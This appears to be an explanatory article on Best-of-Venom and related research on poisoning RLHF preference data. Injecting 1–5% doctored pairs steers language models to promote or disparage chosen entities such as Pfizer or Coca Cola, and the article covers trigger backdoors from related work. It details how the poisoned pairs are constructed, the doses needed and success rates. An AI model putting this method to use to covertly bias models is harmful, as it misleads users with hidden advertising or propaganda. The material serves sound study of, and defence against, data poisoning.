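# Best-of-Venom: poisoning RLHF preference data to steer language models

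## How preference data trains a language model, and how it can be poisoned

Best-of-Venom is a paper about data poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training examples to make the model behave as the tamperer wants. The researchers added doctored examples, equal to 1 to 5% of the original data, to two public datasets of judgements about which of two replies is better. Language models trained on the result came to mention a name picked in advance, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a chosen tone in 18 of the 24 combinations of name, tone and dataset tested. Tim Baumgärtner of TU Darmstadt did the work during an internship at Google, with Yang Gao, Dana Alon and Donald Metzler of Google DeepMind. They posted the paper in April 2024 and revised it that August, and Hugging Face's *COLM2024 papers* lists it as a poster at the First Conference on Language Modeling.

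The attack targets reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce replies that people prefer, or that a model of their judgements scores highly.

### The training loop

A newly built language model has learned little besides how to continue text, so it makes a poor assistant. Developers improve it with preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two replies, one labelled as better than the other. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned two datasets of such pairs, HH-RLHF and SHP. In HH-RLHF, which comes from the AI company Anthropic, a person compared the two replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and picked one. SHP consists of questions and replies from Reddit.

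Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to imitate only the preferred reply from each pair. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe the resulting model's answers as properly formatted but still unreliable.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on the full pairs. It takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, a score. The reward model is usually a language model too. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), it generally has the same architecture as the model it will help to train but is smaller.

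The developer can use the reward model to improve the language model without asking people about every new reply. Baumgärtner and colleagues did this with best-of-N, in which they sampled N replies to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, fine-tuned the language model on the kept replies, and repeated the process. This procedure can quickly amplify a small bias in the scores. Suppose that 5% of a model's replies mention a certain brand, that N is eight, and that the reward model always ranks a reply with the brand above one without it. The chance that at least one of eight replies mentions the brand is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, so about a third of the kept replies will mention it. If the retrained model mentions the brand at that new rate, the next round of selection raises the share to 96%. Real reward models are less consistent and fine-tuning does not reproduce a rate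 exactly, so the actual numbers would differ, but the share would still rise.

Best-of-N training is also called rejection sampling. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used it alone for several versions of Meta's chat model before adding a further stage of reinforcement learning. They sampled replies only from their largest model, with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on them, so any quirk in the reward model's scoring could have reached the whole family. The method is still used. *Helios* (2025), a language model for the energy sector, was also trained using a reward model followed by rejection sampling, and Lambert (2025) includes the method in the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last updated in September 2026.

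*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the name "best-of-N" differently, for a method in which the system samples N replies and shows the user the one with the highest score, with no further training. In both uses, the quality of the result depends on the scores. Sriraman and Block cite theoretical work on reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model without really improving, and a poisoner creates such a flaw deliberately.

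Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are alternatives to best-of-N. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores the language model's replies as it writes them and adjusts the model's parameters to raise those scores, normally with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned starting point. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested neither method, though they expected PPO to be vulnerable as well.

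### From comparisons to scores

Annotators say which reply is better. They do not say by how much, and they never supply a score, so the reward model has to arrive at scores from comparisons alone. The usual tool is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which became, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, the backbone of reward modelling. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt, then

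$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probability.

Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising a loss, averaged over all the pairs in the dataset. For one pair it is

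$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

with the natural logarithm. Say the reward model starts out by giving the preferred reply a score of 1 and the rejected reply a score of 2. The difference is −1, the model's probability for the annotator's choice is 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31. After some training the scores are 4 and 1. Now the difference is 3, the probability is 0.95, and the loss has fallen to about 0.05. The pull that this pair exerts on the scores has shrunk too, by a factor of roughly fifteen, because the slope of the loss is steep where the model is wrong and nearly flat where it is confidently right.

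If someone swaps the labels on that last pair, the difference becomes −3 and the loss rises from 0.05 to 3.05. For any pair, the increase equals the gap between the two scores, which here is 3. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) shows that a flipped label also shifts the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. For a simple linear reward model, this shift doesn't depend on the current parameters, so an attacker could calculate each flip's effect on the gradient before training begins.

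The loss doesn't depend on who wrote a pair or why, so it treats a planted choice the same way as a crowdworker's honest one. The reward model's score is also hard to inspect, because it combines everything people like or dislike about a reply into one number. *Lecture 8* treats this as a weakness of RLHF in general, since real preferences have many dimensions and shift with context. It also helps an attacker, because once the reward model has learned to add points for a brand name, those points look no different from points for being helpful.

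### What the attacker can and cannot do

Preference poisoning means adding or altering preference pairs so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. In Best-of-Venom, the attacker can only add pairs to a dataset that other people will use. The attacker does not control the training, which language model the developer picks, or how the developer uses the data.

The attacker chooses a target entity, which is the name the model should mention, and a target sentiment, positive or negative. An advertiser would get a product mentioned in answers that users take for neutral advice, with no label marking the mention as paid. Negative sentiment would suit someone who wanted to disparage a competitor. Baumgärtner and colleagues also included political subjects, such as refugees and Planned Parenthood, for which the attacker would more plausibly be a propagandist.

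The effect of poisoning depends heavily on whether the poisoned dataset is used in one stage of training or two. RLHF needs many preference pairs, and they are expensive because someone has to recruit annotators and generate replies for them to compare. The preferred reply in each pair can also serve as an example for the model to imitate during SFT. Developers on a budget therefore often download a public dataset and use it for both SFT and the reward model. Rando and Tramèr did this in their own experiments because collecting new annotations would have cost too much.

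Using the same preference data for fine-tuning and for training the reward model helps the attacker. Fine-tuning on poisoned replies makes the language model mention the target entity occasionally, and the poisoned reward model then favors the replies that do. Poisoning only one of the two models makes the attack weaker, because a reward model cannot favor a mention that the language model never writes, and a clean reward model has not been trained to favor the mentions that a poisoned language model does write. Sharing the data is common but not universal. In *RLHFPoison*, for example, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples from one source and trained their reward model on a separate preference dataset.

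Even a thoroughly poisoned reward model does not guarantee that the final language model will be poisoned. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* lists other factors that affect the result, including the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Some training uses no outside preference labels, so this attacker has nothing to poison. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) when it scores replies with fixed rules, such as whether an answer is correct. That protection extends only to tasks with checkable answers, and a simple rule cannot determine, for example, whether a reply is too favorable to a soft drink.

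### Earlier attacks

Researchers had been poisoning chatbot training data for about a year when Best-of-Venom appeared. In April 2023, Shi, Liu and colleagues presented *BadGPT*, which they called the first backdoor attack on the reinforcement learning stage of language model training. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. The trigger in *BadGPT* was the meaningless string "cf".

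Two months later, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied data poisoning to advertising in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*. They asked GPT-3.5 to answer ordinary instructions while mentioning McDonald's, then paired its answers with the original instructions, which didn't mention the brand. They poisoned between 1 and 10% of the fine-tuning data. When asked to name some of Sweden's most famous companies, one resulting model listed McDonald's first. In their main experiments, larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones, although Llama 2, the most recent model they tried, resisted better when the share of poisoned data was low. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, without a reward model.

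Wang and colleagues attacked the reward model with a much more limited attacker, an annotator who can reverse labels but cannot write text. They took pairs in which the annotator had preferred the shorter reply, kept those whose two scores were close so that a reversal would do little damage to the model's ability to judge safety, and reversed the ones with the greatest difference in length. Reversing 5% of the labels raised the average reply from 63 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) to 86. Reversing the same number at random among pairs with shorter preferred replies raised it only to 74 and did more harm to safety. Commercial providers charge by the token, so longer replies cost more.

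Rando and Tramèr had an annotator plant a trigger word that makes the model give harmful replies. They found the reward model easy to corrupt, but had to mislabel around 5% of the data before the behaviour reliably carried over to the final language model. That difference was a reason to doubt whether a small amount of poisoned data could steer a model trained with RLHF.

Best-of-Venom uses no trigger, so anyone who asks an ordinary question may get the planted name in the answer. An advertiser would pay for that, but the developer's own testers may see the name too. The poisoned replies are fluent text that closely resembles the replies already in the dataset, so there is no odd string like "cf" to search for. The attacker can also choose what the replies say, whereas reversing labels can only promote replies that somebody has already written. If none of those mentions Pfizer, reversing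 labels cannot teach the reward model to favour Pfizer. Shu and colleagues' attack already used natural text and a chosen brand without a trigger. Baumgärtner and colleagues extended this approach to the reward model and the training that follows it. Others soon studied poisoned preference data on a larger scale, with *PoisonBench* (2024) testing 21 models. Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted to control tone as well as the name, so they built three kinds of poisoned pair.

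## How the poisoned pairs are built and what the reward model learns

### The two datasets

Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues at Stanford built SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) from questions posted in 18 sections of Reddit, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. They inferred preferences from votes instead of hiring annotators. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so the team kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was also the later one. Both comments needed at least one upvote, so even the rejected reply is often a decent answer. The training portion has 348,718 pairs on 38,984 prompts, about nine per prompt, because a popular question can attract dozens of comments.

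To collect HH-RLHF, Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model and compare the two replies it offered at each turn (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so the labels are noisy. Baumgärtner and colleagues used the helpful-base subset, which has 43,835 training pairs, each with a different prompt. Both replies in each pair are machine-written, whereas people wrote all the replies in SHP.

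### Writing the poisoned replies

The six target entities were Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, Refugees and Shell. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of the 24 combinations of entity, sentiment and dataset.

Best-of-Venom uses PaLM 2, a Google language model, to write the replies. For each prompt, PaLM 2 takes the preferred reply and writes eight similar versions from the standpoint of someone with a good, or bad, opinion of the entity. The method discards any version that omits the entity's name or exceeds 1.5 times the original length, then keeps one of the rest. Prompts are picked at random, regardless of their relevance to the entity, so the names appear in answers on unrelated topics. One answer about German bread ends by promoting Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine.

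### Three kinds of pair

In one HH-RLHF conversation, a person asks how to avoid facial wrinkles. The preferred reply advises protecting the skin early, since wrinkles are harder to get rid of later. PaLM 2's positive version repeats this advice and adds that Coca Cola has been preventing serious thirst for over 130 years. Its negative version gives the same advice, then says science has proved that Coca Cola makes people look older.

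For an attacker promoting Coca Cola, the positive version is the poisoned reply and the negative version is the contrast reply. For an attacker disparaging it, they change places. The remaining ingredient is the rejected reply, the one the crowdworker passed over, which the paper does not print. The promoter's three pairs look like this:

| Kind of pair | Labelled better | Labelled worse |
|---|---|---|
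| Poisoned over rejected | Skin advice plus praise of Coca Cola | The reply the crowdworker passed over |
| Poisoned over contrast | Skin advice plus praise of Coca Cola | Skin advice plus the claim that Coca Cola ages people |
| Rejected over contrast | The reply the crowdworker passed over | Skin advice plus the claim that Coca Cola ages people |

The attacker needs all three kinds of pair, as some invented scores show. If the dataset contained only poisoned-over-rejected pairs, the reward model could fit them by adding, say, 3 points for the words "Coca Cola" in any context. Poisoned-over-contrast pairs teach it to score praise above insults, but it could fit both kinds of pair by adding 3 points for praise and 2 for insults. A reply insulting Coca Cola would then still score higher than an equally good reply that didn't mention it. Rejected-over-contrast pairs push the score for an insult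 below zero.

The poisoned reply and the original preferred reply are each labelled better than the rejected reply, but in separate pairs. No pair compares the two directly, so the labels don't determine which should score higher. The researchers therefore compared the two replies' scores to test whether the poison had outweighed the annotators' preferences.

### How much poison

The researchers added 3,500 pairs to SHP, made up of 2,000 poisoned-over-rejected, 750 poisoned-over-contrast and 750 rejected-over-contrast pairs. They added 2,000 pairs to HH-RLHF, split 1,000, 500 and 500 in the same order.

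The poison ratio differs between training stages. The 3,500 poisoned pairs are 1.0% of SHP's 348,718 pairs. Supervised fine-tuning uses only one reply per prompt, which for SHP is the reply with the most votes, so its training set has 38,984 examples. The researchers added 2,000 poisoned replies to that set, or 5.1%. HH-RLHF has as many prompts as pairs, so the 2,000 poisoned pairs make up 4.6% and the 1,000 poisoned replies added for fine-tuning make up 2.3%. The headline figure of 1 to 5% covers only the pairs. SHP has a lower poison ratio than HH-RLHF for reward model training, but more than twice the ratio for supervised fine-tuning.

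Other papers give both lower and higher estimates of how much poisoned data an attacker needs. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on reward models, cites attacks that manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of the labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a 2025 theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, according to which an attacker who can only add pairs may need a large number of them. The amount presumably depends on how far the attacker wants to move the model, and raising the reward for one name is a small change.

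### What the reward model learned

Each reward model started from FLAN-T5 XL, a Google language model with 3 billion parameters, and was trained for one pass over its dataset, in batches of 32 pairs. On SHP, a poisoned pair appeared about once every three batches.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then tested the reward models on held-out pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the first-named reply higher, averaged over the entities and both sentiments. "Clean" models were trained without poisoned pairs.

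| Comparison | HH-RLHF, clean | HH-RLHF, poisoned | SHP, clean | SHP, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred over rejected | 71.8 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
| Poisoned over rejected | 57.7 | 91.4 | 79.9 | 94.7 |
| Poisoned over preferred | 22.2 | 87.8 | 64.7 | 89.8 |
| Poisoned over contrast | 49.7 | 91.9 | 49.3 | 91.7 |
| Rejected over contrast | 42.3 | 61.1 | 20.1 | 53.9 |
| Preferred over contrast | 77.8 | 78.7 | 35.3 | 70.9 |

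A developer would normally check only the top row, which shows accuracy on the original kind of pair. Poisoning hardly changes that accuracy, and all 24 poisoned models scored between 71.0% and 73.0%. The Stanford team tells users of SHP to expect 72 to 73% from a reward model built on FLAN-T5 XL, so a poisoned model would look normal. Accuracy probably holds steady because ordinary test pairs seldom mention the target entity, so extra points for its name change few rankings.

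That may also be why so few poisoned pairs were enough. Few clean pairs would have mentioned Pfizer or Shell, so little in the data contradicted the poisoned ones, and the poisoned labels were perfectly consistent, unlike the crowdworkers'.

The comparison between poisoned and preferred replies shows the largest effect. On HH-RLHF, the clean model scored the poisoned reply higher in 22.2% of pairs, and the poisoned models did so in 87.8%. On SHP, the figure was 64.7% for the clean model and 89.8% for the poisoned models. The clean model already tended to score PaLM 2's rewrites above the Reddit comments they were based on, perhaps because the rewrites were tidier. Poisoning added about 25 percentage points on SHP and 66 on HH-RLHF.

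On HH-RLHF, sentiment affected the clean reward model's scores more than it affected the gain from poisoning. The clean model scored replies that praised the entity above the preferred reply in 30.5% of pairs, and replies that disparaged it in only 13.9%. Poisoning raised these figures to 95.2% and 80.4%, a gain of roughly 65 points in each case. Coca Cola had both the highest rate after poisoning, 97.0% for praise, and the lowest, 71.4% for disparagement.

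The poisoned models also scored the target sentiment above its opposite in about 92% of pairs. The clean models' averages are bound to be near 50%, since the positive and negative replies swap roles. The poisoned models were much worse at scoring a mention with the opposite sentiment below no mention at all, even though the poison included such pairs. The SHP model trained to promote Coca Cola scored praise above disparagement 87.3% of the time, but it also scored disparagement above the original preferred reply in 77% of pairs, much like the invented model that gave 3 points for praise and 2 for an insult. The SHP model promoting Pfizer had the same flaw. The averages support Baumgärtner and colleagues' conclusion that the poisoned reward models are sensitive to sentiment, but that conclusion overstates what these two models learned.

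### Testing other explanations

The researchers retrained the reward models under three changed conditions. The table shows the two comparisons that best distinguish rewarding the name from rewarding the tone.

| Condition | HH-RLHF, poisoned over preferred | HH-RLHF, preferred over contrast | SHP, poisoned over preferred | SHP, preferred over contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full poison | 87.8 | 78.7 | 89.8 | 70.9 |
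| No contrast replies | 99.6 | 0.6 | 98.1 | 2.0 |
| About half the poison | 86.2 | 20.6 | 78.7 | 61.0 |
| Smaller reward model | 73.6 | 76.1 | 90.2 | 62.2 |

Without contrast replies, the reward models scored almost any mention of the entity above the original preferred reply, even when the mention had the wrong sentiment. The entity had appeared only with the target sentiment in the poisoned training pairs, so nothing in them taught the models to separate the sentiment from the name. An attacker who only wants the name to appear can leave out the contrast pairs. The attack then needs fewer pairs and works better, since the full version scores about 12 points lower on HH-RLHF and 8 points lower on SHP in the comparison with preferred replies.

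Cutting the poison roughly in half had different effects on the two datasets. On HH-RLHF, going from 2,000 poisoned pairs to 1,000 barely changed the reward for the name but removed most of the control over tone. On SHP, going from 3,500 pairs to 2,000, or about 0.6% of the dataset, weakened the reward for the name more than on HH-RLHF and the control over tone less. Results also varied more between entities on HH-RLHF. Testing two amounts of poison per dataset is too little to show how the effect scales with the amount. *PoisonBench* found a log-linear relationship in its own attacks, meaning that the effect plotted against the poison ratio is a straight line when at least one axis is logarithmic.

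A smaller model can also learn the pattern from so few examples. *Best-of-Venom* tested FLAN-T5 Large, whose size the paper gives as 330 million parameters in one place and 770 million in another. The larger figure is close to the 780 million that Stanford lists for its own reward model built on FLAN-T5 Large. On SHP, the smaller model was just as easy to poison. On HH-RLHF, it scored negative mentions above the preferred reply in 53.8% of pairs, compared with 80.4% for the larger model, but there was almost no difference for positive mentions. *PoisonBench* found that a higher parameter count did not in itself make a model more resistant either.

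Reply length is a more serious rival explanation. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that reward models easily learn a bias towards longer replies from their training data. Mentioning Coca Cola usually makes a reply longer, especially in HH-RLHF, where replies are short. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore tested a rule that always picks the longer reply. On SHP, it chose the poisoned reply over the preferred one in 56.8% of pairs, far below the reward models' 89.8%. On HH-RLHF, it did so in 76.8% of pairs, only 11 points below the reward models, and the gap was just 5 points for negative mentions.

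So length may partly explain the result of the comparison with preferred replies on HH-RLHF. The contrast replies are better evidence because they are about as long as the poisoned ones. The length rule did no better than chance at telling the two apart, while the poisoned reward models got about 92% right. The researchers also checked whether the poison worked better when its vocabulary differed more from that of the original replies. The correlation between this difference and the reward models' accuracy was positive but not statistically significant.

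Finally, Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced the target entity in the test replies with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola, Merck for Pfizer or BP for Shell. If the reward models had learned the name alone, the poisoned replies should have lost their advantage. The share of poisoned replies that the models scored above the preferred reply fell from 87.8% to 63.8% on HH-RLHF and from 89.8% to 75.4% on SHP. They take the drop as evidence that the models respond to the entity itself and don't rely strongly on accidental patterns in PaLM 2's writing.

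The drop shows that the name matters, but much of the effect remained without it. The clean models' 22.2% and 64.7% are a rough baseline, although they come from replies with the original names. Against that baseline, more than half of the increase on HH-RLHF remained after the swap, as did about two-fifths of the increase on SHP. The reward models must therefore also have learned something broader than the name, perhaps to reward mentioning a company of that type or inserting an opinion into an answer.

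The spillover was greatest for some close substitutes. The HH-RLHF model trained to favour praise of Coca Cola scored the same praise of Pepsi above the preferred reply in 86.4% of pairs. The SHP model trained to favour attacks on Coca Cola scored those attacks above the preferred reply in 87.1% of pairs, and the same attacks on Pepsi in 86.9%.

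## How training against the poisoned reward model changes the language model

Baumgärtner and colleagues ran three rounds of best-of-N for each of the 24 combinations of entity, sentiment and dataset. They first fine-tuned the language model, the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 XXL, for one pass over the preferred replies, including the poisoned ones. In each round, the model generated 32 replies to every prompt for the poisoned reward model to choose from.

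With 32 samples per prompt, even a very rare mention of the target entity can spread quickly. If 2% of the model's replies name the entity, the chance that at least one of 32 does so is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. Selection can therefore pass a mention to the next round for at most about 48% of prompts, because the rest have none to pick. This calculation assumes that mentions are equally likely for every prompt, and the limit is lower if they cluster on a few subjects.

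*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences (2024)* proves that a model repeatedly retrained on selected samples of its own output converges on whatever earns the highest reward, and that the variation in reward vanishes. If naming Pfizer always raises the reward, the model ends up naming Pfizer in every answer.

### What happened in the 24 runs

The researchers measured the percentage of test prompts for which the top-ranked reply mentioned the entity with the target sentiment. PaLM 2 judged the sentiment and agreed with the researchers' labels on 90% of 480 replies, but on only 80% for the negative runs on HH-RLHF. The table shows this percentage of prompts after fine-tuning and after the third round of best-of-N.

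| Target entity | HH-RLHF, positive | HH-RLHF, negative | SHP, positive | SHP, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifa | 9.2 → 100.0 | 1.9 → 55.7 | 24.4 → 99.7 | 13.3 → 38.9 |
| Coca Cola | 7.9 → 99.9 | 0.8 → 11.2 | 3.2 → 6.1 | 3.8 → 2.8 |
| Pfizer | 11.6 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 29.8 → 99.5 | 9.7 → 18.4 |
| Planned Parenthood | 12.1 → 99.5 | 2.4 → 75.2 | 18.9 → 96.3 | 2.7 → 1.2 |
| Refugees | 3.1 → 99.7 | 0.3 → 1.9 | 8.1 → 33.9 | 3.0 → 16.4 |
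| Shell | 13.9 → 99.9 | 1.5 → 52.2 | 31.1 → 93.4 | 5.3 → 3.0 |

Baumgärtner and colleagues called an attack successful if the percentage trended upward and reached at least 10% after three rounds. By that standard, 11 of the 12 positive attacks and 7 of the 12 negative ones succeeded, 18 in total. The negative attack on Pfizer in SHP only loosely meets the standard, because its percentage rose from 9.7% to 19.0% in the first round and then stopped rising.

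Before training against the reward model began, fine-tuning had already produced praise in about 10% of the HH-RLHF replies on average and disparagement in 1%, although the attacker had added the same number of poisoned replies in each case. On SHP, the averages were 19% and 6%. The HH-RLHF reward models also favoured disparagement less strongly than praise.

The positive attack on Pfizer in HH-RLHF was a full success within two rounds. The share of replies praising the company rose from 11.6% to 72.6% in the first round and to 99.9% in the second. The positive attack on refugees in SHP was a partial success. The share of replies praising refugees rose from 8.1% to 25.0% in the first round, but by only nine more points over the next two.

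Coca Cola was the only positive target that failed. On SHP, the share of replies praising it rose from 3.2% to 3.8%, then 5.4% and finally 6.1%. A starting rate of 3.2% allows a rise to at most about 65% in the next round, so too few mentions can't fully explain the failure. The reward model didn't look weak in testing either. It scored PaLM 2's praise of Coca Cola above the original preferred reply in 94.0% of pairs.

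Baumgärtner and colleagues looked at how the reward models ranked all 32 replies to each prompt. In successful runs, the replies naming the entity ranked at the top, even when there were only a few of them. In less successful runs, they were spread more evenly through the ranking. The researchers suspect that the language model's mentions differed from those in the PaLM 2 text on which the reward model had learned its bias. In one example that fits this idea, a user asks about adding butter and garlic to frozen chicken wings, and the model gives a long list of cooking steps before suggesting a cold Coca Cola with the meal. In such a long answer, the brand may have little effect on the score compared with everything else.

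In some runs, the model also learned to name the target more reliably than to adopt the intended tone. In the negative attack on Planned Parenthood in HH-RLHF, 99.8% of the final replies named the organisation, but PaLM 2 classified only 75.2% as negative about it. Some of that gap may be classification error.

In 11 of the 24 runs, at least 95% of the final replies named the entity, whatever the user had asked. This would make for a poor attack in practice, because a developer would notice after trying a handful of prompts. In one SHP example, a user asks what size of breathing tube would suit a polar bear, and after three rounds the model answers that Pfizer's vaccines and medicines work well with bears. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive and suggest targeting certain prompts, but they did not test this. The attacker also can't control the number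 of rounds, so an entity mentioned too rarely to attract notice after one round may appear in almost every reply after three.

Some of the failures look more useful than the successes to an advertiser who wants to stay hidden. In the Coca Cola run, 6.1% of answers (about one in sixteen) praised the brand. For comparison, in *PoisonBench*, which used other models, clean models named Starbucks at most three times in 8,552 replies. The Coca Cola run failed mainly at amplification, since fine-tuning alone had already produced half of those mentions.

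### Can an attacker predict success?

Baumgärtner and colleagues propose two thresholds. The reward model should score the poisoned reply above the original preferred reply in at least 82.8% of pairs, and the fine-tuned language model should mention the entity with the target sentiment more than 5.3% of the time. Sorting the 24 runs by these thresholds gives the following counts.

| Measure before best-of-N | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed |
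|---|---|---|
| Reward model at or above 82.8% | 17 | 3 |
| Reward model below 82.8% | 1 | 3 |
| Mention rate above 5.3% | 12 | 0 |
| Mention rate of 5.3% or less | 6 | 6 |

Almost every successful attack used a reward model above the first threshold. The exception was the negative attack on Coca Cola in HH-RLHF, which reached 11.2% with a reward model at only 71.4%. Baumgärtner and colleagues note that attacks with other weak reward models might also succeed with longer training. Three SHP attacks failed even with reward models above the threshold, including the positive attack on Coca Cola.

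In these runs, every attack that started with a mention rate above 5.3% succeeded, but so did half of those that started lower. The positive attack on refugees in HH-RLHF started at 3.1% and ended at 99.7%, and the negative one on Planned Parenthood went from 2.4% to 75.2%. These results contradict Baumgärtner and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a clean language model that already names the entity more than 5.3% of the time.

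It is also unclear what the 5.3% measures. The text describes it as the share of samples from the fine-tuned model that name the entity, but the same figures appear in a table that the paper elsewhere treats as counting only top-ranked replies. The two shares could differ greatly. If the reward model always picked a reply that named the entity when one was available, only about 0.2% of all samples would have to name it to produce a rate of 5.3% among top-ranked replies.

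Both thresholds were chosen after seeing the 24 results. The attacker poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data in every run, so the results cannot show what happens when one stage is clean. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* later tested that case for attacks with a trigger.

### Other models and training methods

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained only FLAN-T5 XXL, using best-of-N. They conjectured that other language models would give similar results because the attack does not require a particular model size or architecture. They also expected similar results with PPO because reward rose steadily during training.

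DPO is a harder case to predict, because it has no rounds of sampling and selection to amplify a rare mention. For each preference pair it minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_0(y_+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_0(y_-)}\right)$$

Here y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one, π is the probability the model being trained gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The formula is the reward model's loss with the change in a reply's probability in place of the score. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the rejected reply less likely, without making the poisoned reply more likely.

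*PoisonBench* (ICML 2025) tested DPO on 22 models. It used GPT-4o-mini to insert one of four terms (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration) into preferred replies from HH-RLHF. The attack poisoned 3% of the preference data and left the fine-tuning data clean. Unlike Best-of-Venom, it used the question "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt as a trigger and did not try to control the tone.

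Success was measured as the increase in how often a model named the entity when the trigger was present, compared with a clean model. Averaged over the four names, this increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14b, so the conjecture that other models would behave similarly does not hold for this form of the attack. The increase also varied by name. For Llama-3-8b, it was 86 points for Trump and 6 for Tesla.

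Larger models were not reliably more resistant to the attack. In the Qwen-2.5 family, average success was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. Both Yi models resisted the attack, and even when Yi-1.5-9b was trained for five passes instead of one, the increase stayed below 10 points for the two names tested.

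Some of this apparent resistance depends on the trigger. The Tesla attack on Llama-3-8b gained 6 points with the trigger "What do you think?" but 97 with the out-of-place word "SUDO". A model that resists one trigger may therefore be vulnerable to another, and the ranking of models is weak evidence about attacks that use no trigger.

Poisoning the fine-tuning data instead of the preference data raised average success from 4 to 86 points for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and from 43 to 95 for Llama-3-8b. Best-of-Venom poisons both kinds of data, so the main *PoisonBench* results probably understate how vulnerable these models would be to it when a developer uses one dataset for both stages.

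*PoisonBench* also gives the best evidence on dose, since Baumgärtner and colleagues varied the amount of poison only for the reward model and never followed the smaller doses through to the language model. The *PoisonBench* researchers varied the poison ratio from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the logarithm of the mention rate. For Tesla on Llama-3-8b they obtained

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

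where f is the share of replies that name Tesla and r is the poison ratio. With natural logarithms, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the rate by about four. The fitted rate is 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a ratio of 1% and 4.5% at 3%. *PoisonBench* concludes that even a minimal amount of poison can change behaviour substantially, but this curve shows the reverse at the low end, where a ratio of 0.1% raises the rate by only about 15%.

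The fit fails for some entities. For Trump on Llama-3-8b, the loosest of the six fits, the formula predicts an impossible mention rate of 189% at a poison ratio of 3%. For Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14b, it predicts 6.5%, but the rate in the main experiment was 65%. A ratio may also be the wrong measure of dose. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents planted in pretraining data could make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger, regardless of the amount of clean data.

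A more recent DPO experiment is closer to Best-of-Venom in that it targets tone. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attempt to make models disparage AI, unasked, whenever a prompt was about it. The attack had limited success even with 10% of the HH-RLHF pairs poisoned. The paper suggests that DPO's focus on relative preference may explain this. What the models learned from the poisoned pairs carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts.

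In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning only 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, was enough to plant a trigger that made DPO-trained models give harmful replies. They compared this with at least 4% for PPO, a figure they took from Rando and Tramèr instead of running PPO themselves.

The low figure depends on carefully selecting which pairs to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean model with DPO and found the pairs in which it most strongly favoured the preferred reply. They then added the trigger to those prompts and swapped the labels. When they picked pairs at random, the attack on DPO needed 4 to 5% of the data to be poisoned, much like attacks on PPO. Rando and Tramèr had found that a similar selection method did not help against PPO.

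The attack also took several passes over the data to have much effect. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 model's replies on a scale from 1 to 5. With 0.5% selected pairs, the rating was 2.09 after two passes, barely above the 1.99 for the same number of random pairs. After five passes it was 3.42, about the same as with 4% random pairs.

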